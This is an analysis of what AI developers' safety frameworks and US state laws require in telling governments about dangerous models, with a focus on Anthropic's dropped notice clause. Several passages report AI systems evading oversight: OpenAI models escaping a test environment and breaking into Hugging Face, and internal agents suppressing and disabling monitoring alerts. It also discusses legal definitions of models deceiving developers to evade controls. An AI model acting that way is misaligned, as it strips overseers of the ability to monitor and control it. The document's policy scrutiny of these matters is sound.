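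The clause also had no deadline. Anthropic could have sent a notice as soon as it made its decision, or on the day it released the model. Version 2.2 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to tell the board "promptly" about breaches of the policy that posed a material risk, but it did not require prompt notice to the government.

Anthropic also did not specify what a notice would contain, so a single sentence naming the model would have been enough. To act on it, an agency would have had to ask which ability had caused concern, how strong the evidence was, whether the new safeguards were working, and when customers would get access, but Anthropic had not promised to answer these questions.

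Because the policy was voluntary, it set no penalty for failing to send a notice. Employees could report a breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the yearly outside review might have caught one. But the review covered only the policy's "main procedural commitments", and Anthropic had not settled which those were. Anthropic also promised to publish information about possible breaches from time to time. In October 2024, for example, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. The public might have learned of a missed notice this way, if Anthropic had chosen to disclose it.

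### The footnote on unreleased models

Footnote 18 of version 2.2 described a second way that Anthropic might inform the government. Anthropic had promised to publish summaries of its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards when it deployed the model. If it did not deploy a model publicly, because it was still training the model or giving access only to a limited group, it expected that it would "likely instead share evaluation details" with a relevant US government entity. Version 2.0 had the same footnote under a different number.

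The word "likely" makes the footnote more a forecast than a promise, but it covered models that the notice clause did not. Anthropic wrote a capability report to show that a model was far enough *below* the thresholds, so officials might have received test details even for a model that Anthropic considered safe under ASL-2. They could then have questioned that conclusion.

Together, the clause and the footnote would have meant that the government received a notice about an unreleased model above ASL-2, and probably also the supporting evidence, while the public received neither.

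### Claude Opus 4

The clause first became relevant with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to the model in May 2025 as a precaution, and its policy called for a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. On a plain reading of the clause, Anthropic also had to notify the government, even though it had not concluded that the model was over the weapons threshold.

The policy does not show whether Anthropic sent that notice, to which agency, or when. It did not require Anthropic to publish a notice or confirm sending one, so Anthropic could have complied without leaving a public record, and the lack of one is not evidence of a breach.

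Anthropic announced the new protections on its website, so officials could learn about them when everyone else did. A private notice would have helped officials only if it had come earlier or contained more information. The clause required neither, so a one-line message on the day of the announcement would have satisfied it.

Read literally, the clause also applied to every later model that needed ASL-3, because Anthropic had promised a notice whenever "a model" needed more than ASL-2. Anthropic could have ended up routinely sending a notice with each major model. An agency might have found these notices useful for keeping track of what Anthropic had built, but it would have had trouble telling from them which models were new causes for concern.

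### How the clause disappeared

The clause was already gone from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As for the rest of the old list, Anthropic kept the yearly third-party review in almost the same words, replaced its promise of public summaries with longer Risk Reports, and expanded the role of outside experts. Along with the notice clause, it removed the footnote on unreleased models and a note about its plan to share its confidential list of worrying weapons-related abilities with AI safety institutes.

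A reader could easily have missed these changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to record any differences between versions in a changelog. In the entry for version 3.0, it called the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and linked to a post explaining it, but did not list the individual changes. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic provides redlines (copies with the edits marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. The changelog in version 3.4 lists typo corrections from July 2026 but has no entry for the removal of the promise to notify the government.

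Most of the public argument over version 3.0 was about changes other than the removal of the notification promise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* listed three key changes: the split between Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry, the new safety roadmap, and outside review of Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi noted that nearly all mainstream coverage presented the change as a retreat from core safety promises, above all the promise not to scale models to a dangerous level without adequate safeguards. The blogger credited Anthropic with openly admitting that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other and coordinate.

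Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite does not explain why it would stop notifying the government. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose its place at the frontier, but it can notify an agency without slowing down. Notification does carry some risks, since officials might leak what they learn, ask for a delay, or take an interest in using the model themselves. On the day version 3.0 appeared, according to The Indian Express, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude. The dispute shows that a company may not want to tell every part of its government about a powerful new model, though the timing is not evidence that the dispute influenced the policy.

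Anthropic may have removed the clause for more mundane reasons. The clause depended on the ASL-2 standard, and in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped using the levels to define what future models would need. It also decided to handle legal requirements in separate documents, so it may have thought that new laws made a voluntary notice unnecessary. Or it may have thought the government would learn more from detailed public reports than from a notice.

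In a second post on the rewrite, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change it at any time. The removal of the notice clause suggests that Anthropic could change the earlier versions at any time too. It had written "will notify" without the hedging it used in the footnote, but it removed the promise after sixteen months.

### What replaced it

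Under version 3.4, Anthropic has six ways of informing people outside its management about a model's risks, and only one is addressed to officials.

| Provision | What sets it off | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old notice clause (version 2.2) | A model needs more than ASL-2 | A US government entity | None |
| Risk Report | The calendar | The public, with redactions | Every three to six months |
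| Analysis of a released model | Public deployment of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | The public | On deployment |
| Analysis of an internal model | A determination that it could pose risks of misalignment or automated research well beyond those already analysed | The public | 30 days after the determination |
| Notice to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approval of a Risk Report | Both bodies | "Promptly" |
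| External review | A heavily redacted Risk Report on a model past the automated research threshold, or a request from the trust | Outside reviewers, and usually the public | Reviewers have 30 days to comment |
| Policy recommendations | The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Policymakers | None |

A Risk Report gives a government far more information than the old clause guaranteed. Anthropic must describe its evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it relies on the argument that competitors pose much the same danger, it must describe what it has done to encourage regulation, including its contact with policymakers.

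Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, including a section on how the company reviews models before using them internally. Anthropic also grades its confidence in each claim. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to it, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. An official, an independent researcher or a government outside the United States could challenge judgements like these.

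The disadvantage is that officials have to rely on the public report. Anthropic may remove details from it to protect trade secrets or privacy, comply with national security restrictions, or avoid helping attackers. Since version 3.4, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full report, but Anthropic does not promise any government a copy.

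The reports can also disclose a discovery late. Each one covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report published on 31 January covers models as of 1 January, and on 2 January someone finds a prompting method that takes an existing public model past the weapons threshold. Anthropic could leave this out of the January report, and the next one might not come out until 31 July, almost seven months after the discovery. The analyses between reports would not cover it either, because the model would be neither a new release nor internal.

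The old clause would have applied as soon as such a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. But it had no deadline, so it would not have guaranteed an earlier warning. The government would also have learned little from a notice if the model already had ASL-3 protections, because the notice would not have had to describe the new danger.

The board and the trust receive the Risk Report, the decisions of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and feedback from staff, but this does not directly inform any government. Since version 3.2, the trust has also had the right to regular briefings and the power to request an outside review. It could use that power to press for more openness, but it has no duty to alert officials.

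External review gives a government an independent opinion, which the old clause did not. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend on it for their success. They see everything except what Anthropic removes for legal reasons, and they can publicly criticise its reasoning and its redactions. They receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, so their comments should appear about five weeks after that. Anthropic's criteria allow it to choose a government testing institute as a reviewer but do not require it to. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, including national security matters, so a private reviewer who found something alarming might be unable to pass on the details.

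In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This is weak evidence, because the article is an AI-written summary of the newspaper's report and does not identify which threshold was involved. If it was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would need an outside reviewer for any heavily redacted Risk Report on the model, but its policy would still not require it to notify a government.

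The policy recommendations come closest to the old clause. Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to novel weapons, and to tell them the most worrying ways someone could use AI to make one. A health ministry could do more with this than with a bare notice, and "policymakers" need not be American. But Anthropic sets no date for sharing this information and does not promise to mention that a model has crossed the threshold. It could send general advice about a type of threat without revealing that it had a model capable of creating one.

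### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Removing the clause matters most for a model that can help design a new biological weapon but Anthropic does not release. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to notify the US government, and would probably have shared its test results. Under version 3.4, it has to publish an analysis of an internal model only if the model poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Risk Reports cover internal models on the same basis, so a weapons risk alone would not require Anthropic to publish an analysis of the model or cover it in a Risk Report.

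Version 3.0 was broader. In it, Anthropic promised an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks under any of its capability thresholds, including those for weapons. Anthropic probably narrowed the promise in version 3.3, though it wrote in the changelog only that this version "refines our approach" to these analyses. Even under the narrower promise, a model good enough at biology to pose such risks might also be good enough at AI research to require an analysis, or Anthropic might choose to report on it anyway.

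Anthropic may now keep more of its strongest models unreleased for longer. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but it delays the analysis that Anthropic would have to publish when it released them. Thieves could still target the weights, and version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to warn the US government that the models have become more dangerous.

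## What other developers promise to tell governments

Anthropic's clause was a promise by one company to one government. The closest to a shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies agreed to at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They are voluntary, like the companies' own frameworks, but the signatories include most of the leading developers and a few Chinese ones.

### What the companies agreed in Seoul

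Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and to be open about how it implements the framework. It may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share the "more detailed information which cannot be shared publicly" with trusted actors, including its home government or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

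Under this wording, a company shares information with its government because the information is unfit to publish, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. If a model crossed a biological weapons threshold in March and the company planned to release it with a full system card in September, the company could argue that everything relevant would become public then, and send its government nothing for six months. The commitments set no deadline that would prevent this. Another company could send officials a confidential account of its data centre security every year without ever having a dangerous model.

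Companies should also define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". Officials may therefore help set a threshold, but the commitments include no specific promise to tell them when a model crosses it. Companies must also explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that they are not.

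The sentence names only "home" governments, which leaves out most of the governments that might need a warning. Cohere's home government is Canada's, Naver's is South Korea's, and G42's is that of the United Arab Emirates, but people in other countries can also use or misuse their models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so it isn't obvious which government is its home government.

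The Seoul commitments apply to Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere, regardless of what their own frameworks add. METR compared the frameworks of twelve signatories, none of them Chinese. Zhipu AI, a Chinese signatory, has not published a framework, so it has no published thresholds that could trigger a notice to a government.

### Google DeepMind: "unmitigated and material risk"

Google DeepMind has made a more specific promise. When it released version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that Google "will share" information with government authorities when models pose unmitigated material risks to public safety. But according to ConductAtlas's question-and-answer version of the policy, the company's own wording is that it "aims to share" the information. That wording would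 make it hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken its promise if it didn't share the information.

The promise applies only if Google DeepMind assesses that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) and that this poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Anthropic's clause did not have the second condition, so it applied even if the stronger protections were already in place and working well.

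The word "unmitigated" excludes most of the cases a government would want to hear about. Under the next version of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), a model may reach a critical capability level (CCL) for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. Before releasing that model, the company adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the company has mitigated it and has no reason to send a notice. Otherwise, the company doesn't release the model, and can argue that an unreleased model poses no material risk to the public.

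Whether a risk is unmitigated is hardest to judge in the months before release. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind needs deployment safeguards against misuse only when it offers a model to outsiders, and can keep developing the model and using it internally without them. A model with a dangerous ability could therefore be on the company's servers for some time with few restrictions on what it will do for staff. An official might well call that risk unmitigated. Google DeepMind, which makes the assessment, could reply that its security measures protect the weights.

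The clause would apply more clearly if something went wrong later, for example if users found a jailbreak that defeated the safeguards and the company could not fix it, or if someone stole the weights. The government would then receive something closer to an incident report than a notice that a model had reached a threshold.

Weak safeguards at other companies could also make a notice less likely. Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Even if that is right, the total danger is greater with two such models available than with one, so a government preparing for an attack would want to know about both.

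Google DeepMind might also assess a model late. It commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model externally, but may skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. It checks for large gains in ability after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, and runs its risk process at other points "as appropriate". But it could still use a model internally for a while before formally deciding whether the model has reached a CCL.

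The clause covers only CCLs, so two earlier signals would not trigger it. One is an alert threshold on an early-warning test. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind works out how close the model is to a CCL and draws up a response plan, with help from outside experts if needed. The other is a Tracked Capability Level, a lower threshold that the company introduced in version 3.1 for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One of the two new levels concerns models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that they might undermine human control. A model at that level could worry a government a good deal without triggering the clause.

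If the clause applied, the information might include the model's relevant characteristics, the test results, and the plans for reducing the risk. Google DeepMind does not promise to include any of these and sets no deadline. It does not specify which authorities are "appropriate", so it could inform British officials, American ones, or both.

In another passage of version 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, to inform its own development and release practices. This is a way for the company to get advice. For instance, it could ask officials how to test for nuclear risks without telling them what its latest model can do.

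Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from April 2026 and was the latest version the company listed in July. The company announced it in a short addition to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had introduced version 3.0. Neither that post nor *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, mentions a change to the notice clause.

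### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's own policy is the Preparedness Framework, which has High and Critical levels. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI had made a voluntary promise to notify governments, the Preparedness Framework would be the natural place for it.

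In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not promise to tell any government that a model is High or Critical. To help the public, governments and other companies trust that it follows the policy, it says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category, and its reasons for going ahead with "major deployments". If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this.

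OpenAI makes these disclosures when it deploys a model, so it may not make one for a model it holds back. In November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back until it could meet its safety standards. Officials could read that in the company's post, but OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework did not require it to share the test results with anyone. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, may ask for a summary of a model's results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information.

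The Preparedness Framework comes closest to a threshold notice in its treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model could meaningfully help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat, OpenAI might strengthen safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors", which would almost certainly involve telling them about the model. But OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response", and it has no equivalent for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the areas in which it actually rates models High or Critical. In those areas, it plans to contribute to better public policy, pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence, which it could do without mentioning any particular model.

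In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to report only incidents to governments. It will look into an incident, work out whether the law requires a report, and if so send information to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". It will also consider whether any other outreach is "advisable", including under voluntary commitments, but it does not commit to making any report that the law does not require.

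The same document has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top two closely follow the wording of High and Critical. OpenAI also says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It has a procedure for deciding that a model has reached a higher tier and another for contacting the authorities, but such a decision does not trigger contact. The incident procedure does mention regulators, as a way OpenAI may learn of an incident ("notification from regulators or the press").

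OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower bar for serious harm than its Preparedness Framework, counting risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But it covers mainly released models, and includes internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise from a model getting around oversight. It might not cover an internal model that could help make a biological weapon but showed no sign of evading oversight.

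OpenAI also writes a report for each model the document covers, describing its risk assessment and safeguards. It promises to publish details in system cards or similar documents, but leaves it to the law to determine whether officials receive the report. For models under the EU's AI Act, it will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Every six months, it considers whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it won't deem an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

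OpenAI says the Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the framework goes no further than that on notifying governments. Neither document includes a voluntary promise to report threshold crossings.

The GovAI reviewer doubts that companies need separate compliance frameworks and welcomes Google DeepMind's choice not to write one. Separate documents make it harder to find out what a company has promised, because a reader has to check both and work out which applies. But OpenAI's separate documents let a reader see that its only firm promise to contact the authorities is in the one written for legal compliance.

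### What OpenAI did with Astra

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It announced this publicly the next day, sooner than any framework required. OpenAI described the threshold, the work it was pausing, and the new security controls, but gave no test scores. It also promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model.

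A government that followed OpenAI's website would therefore have known within about a day, while the company was still uncertain. This was much better than a notice on the day of release, and it weakens the argument that a company needs weeks to prepare a message. In June 2025, OpenAI had similarly described its preparations in public as its models approached the High level for biology.

But both announcements were voluntary. If OpenAI reached the same conclusion about another model, it could say nothing until release without breaching the Preparedness Framework. The August post also doesn't establish whether any agency was told before the public. OpenAI was offering agencies a chance to test the model, which could give them far more information than a short notice, but it did not name the agencies or set a date.

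OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework partly because one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's new monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires roughly 20% extra computation, but the company's policy still had no deadline for telling a government about a dangerous model.

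In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a process for reporting safety problems internally. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It added that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. These documents would give officials a lot to examine if OpenAI sent them copies. A revised Preparedness Framework could include a promise to send them, or a simpler promise to notify a government whenever the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is High or Critical, or can't rule that out.

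### The promises compared

| Developer and document | Trigger | Recipient | Strength | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Seoul signatories, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere | Information is too sensitive to publish | Trusted actors, including home governments | "Should", "as appropriate" | None | "More detailed information" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | "Appropriate" authorities | "Aims to" | None | Possibly model details, test results and mitigation plans |
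| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2: High or Critical | No promise to notify | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2: nuclear and radiological | A model could meaningfully help create a threat | "Appropriate US government actors" | "Potential response" | None | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | An incident that the law requires it to report | "Appropriate authorities" | "Will" | As the law requires | Relevant findings from its investigation and response |
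| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | A model needs more than ASL-2 | A US government entity | "Will notify" | None | Not specified |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No promise to notify | – | – | – | – |

Only two of these promises use the word "will". Anthropic has withdrawn one, and in the other, OpenAI promises to obey the law. Google DeepMind's promise is the only one still in place that ties informing a government to a capability threshold in the company's main risk areas, and it also has the most conditions. None of the voluntary promises has a deadline.

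### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues did the most detailed grading. They sorted their criteria into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The twelve frameworks scored from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

These totals are a poor guide to whether a company will warn a government. A promise to inform officials can account for only a small part of a score built from 65 criteria, so a company could drop that promise and hardly move in the ranking. The most widespread gaps Stelling and colleagues found were in other areas. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, specify which capabilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks. The first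 two gaps affect notification indirectly, because a company that has not decided how much risk is too much has no set threshold for calling the remaining risk "material" and notifying the government.

The GovAI review of version 3.1 gives no score but looks more closely at outsiders' role in Google DeepMind's decisions. The reviewer thinks the update improves the framework overall, mainly through the Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard, but finds that external accountability is "still limited". Google DeepMind may involve outside parties as needed, but it doesn't commit to when or how it would do so, what role they would play, or what information they would receive. The governance section also doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when people inside the company disagree.

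The reviewer wants Google DeepMind to commit to seeking outside input in defined circumstances, as Anthropic has done for some of its Risk Reports. Google DeepMind could similarly strengthen its clause on governments by naming the agencies it would contact, replacing "aims to" with "will", and sending the notice when a model reaches a CCL, whether or not it believes the risk is under control.

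## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report

A company that breaks a voluntary promise to inform a government normally risks only its reputation. Since January 2026, however, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to seek penalties from large developers that depart from their own published frameworks. New York and Illinois have copied most of that law, and their versions take effect in January 2027. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. All four laws require developers to send information to a public authority, but none requires a separate notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. An authority may still learn of a crossing from a filing required for another reason.

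### Which developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

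The count of operations includes later training as well as the original training run. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage would have been enough alone.

A company can work out before training begins whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but compute is a poor guide to what the model can do. Better training methods let a developer get the same abilities from less computation, so a model just under the threshold could be better at biology than an older one well over it. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

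Under California's SB 53, a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to report dangerous incidents and publish basic facts about the model. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or send the state risk assessments. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not use them against a start-up that failed to report an incident.

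### How California made frameworks binding

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, what protections it applies when a model reaches one, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify the protections, so a company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it.

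"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model that merely helps a criminal gang hack a power grid might not qualify, because humans would be directing the attack.

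If a large developer breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

A promise to notify a government would become enforceable if a company put it in the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contained its notice clause for the first eight weeks of 2026. If that policy counted as Anthropic's framework under the law, California could have sought a penalty for a missed notice. But a company can use a separate document for legal compliance, as OpenAI has since done with its Frontier Governance Framework, and then argue that its other promises remain voluntary.

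SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "will notify" in its framework risks a penalty if it doesn't notify, and writing "may notify" instead removes most of that risk. Companies can delete a promise without permission. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to cover every deletion.

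A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Officials would therefore usually learn from a public web page, at release, that a model had crossed a threshold. Some details might be missing, because developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

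SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, so even a restricted release to a few customers requires a report. Giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore run a model on its own servers and have outsiders test it for months before the law required it to publish anything about the model.

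### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event qualify:

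- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

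If a foreign state stole the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, the theft would not meet the first definition until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth definition can be met before anyone is harmed. It depends on what a model does, so a model that has crossed a weapons threshold but behaves perfectly would not trigger a report under that definition.

It can be hard to tell whether an event fits the fourth definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and whether the episode demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe on the scale the law requires. A clearer candidate came in October. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to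 the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report on either event, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

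In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and the request suggests that OpenAI did not think the law already dealt with it adequately.

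### The quarterly summaries of internal risk

The provision in SB 53 that comes closest to requiring a threshold notice covers internal use. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of whether using their own frontier models in-house could lead to a catastrophe. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

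A summary is due even if nothing has gone wrong, unlike an incident report. It also covers models that the company has not released and goes directly to a government, which distinguishes it from a transparency report. The developer's framework must also describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use and reviews those assessments before using a model extensively in-house. A company that follows its framework should therefore have assessments to summarise. If one of them found that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold for automated research, a candid summary would include that finding.

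For incident reports, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law has no such list for risk assessment summaries, so developers decide how much detail to give. A company could write that it had assessed its internal models and judged the risk acceptable, without naming the models, the thresholds or the test results. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but leaving out a threshold crossing is not obviously misleading if the company honestly reports its conclusion about the risk.

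The words "internal use" could also let a company omit some risks. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, but the summaries only have to cover risks from using it internally. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen. If trusted employees use it only for coding, the main danger is that someone steals the weights. That is a risk from storage, so the company could argue that it doesn't belong in the summary.

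Even a full summary could arrive months after a model crosses a threshold. If a company sends one on 1 January and determines on 2 January that a model has crossed a threshold, the next is due on 1 April, 89 days later. A company that chose to report every six months would have until 1 July, 180 days later. California does not require the office to approve the schedule, although a court might find a very long one unreasonable.

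The summary might then go no further than the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list internal-use summaries among the documents the office may share. The office must also restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An official who read in one that a model could help make a biological weapon might have good reason to call federal health authorities, but this part of the law doesn't clearly permit it.

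According to the California Legislature's bill analysis, amendments replaced the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internal models with the confidential summaries. Independent researchers therefore can't tell whether the summaries have any substance.

Employees could fill some of the gap. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These staff may well be the first to know that a model has crossed a threshold. But they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities are dangerous, which is harder to show if the model's safeguards appear to be working. According to the bill analysis, amendments removed contractors from these protections.

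### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. The two states' framework and transparency-report requirements are nearly identical (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical), except that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

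New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California.

The "reasonable belief" test matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose engineers see logs on 1 March that strongly suggest a model deceived its monitors, and confirm it on 15 March. A company that treated the confirmation as the discovery could wait until 30 March to report to California, but its New York report would be due on 4 March. None of the state laws applies the same test to threshold crossings, although companies often have unconfirmed signs of a crossing that they cannot rule out.

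New York also requires the summaries of internal risk, and improves on California's rules in two ways. A developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office may also share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, taking into account matters such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate. New York could therefore pass a warning to the federal government more easily than California could.

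Large developers must also register. From January 2027, New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) provision bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years or when the information changes, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file. The office will therefore know whom to call about a dangerous model, but the statement doesn't have to describe any model's abilities.

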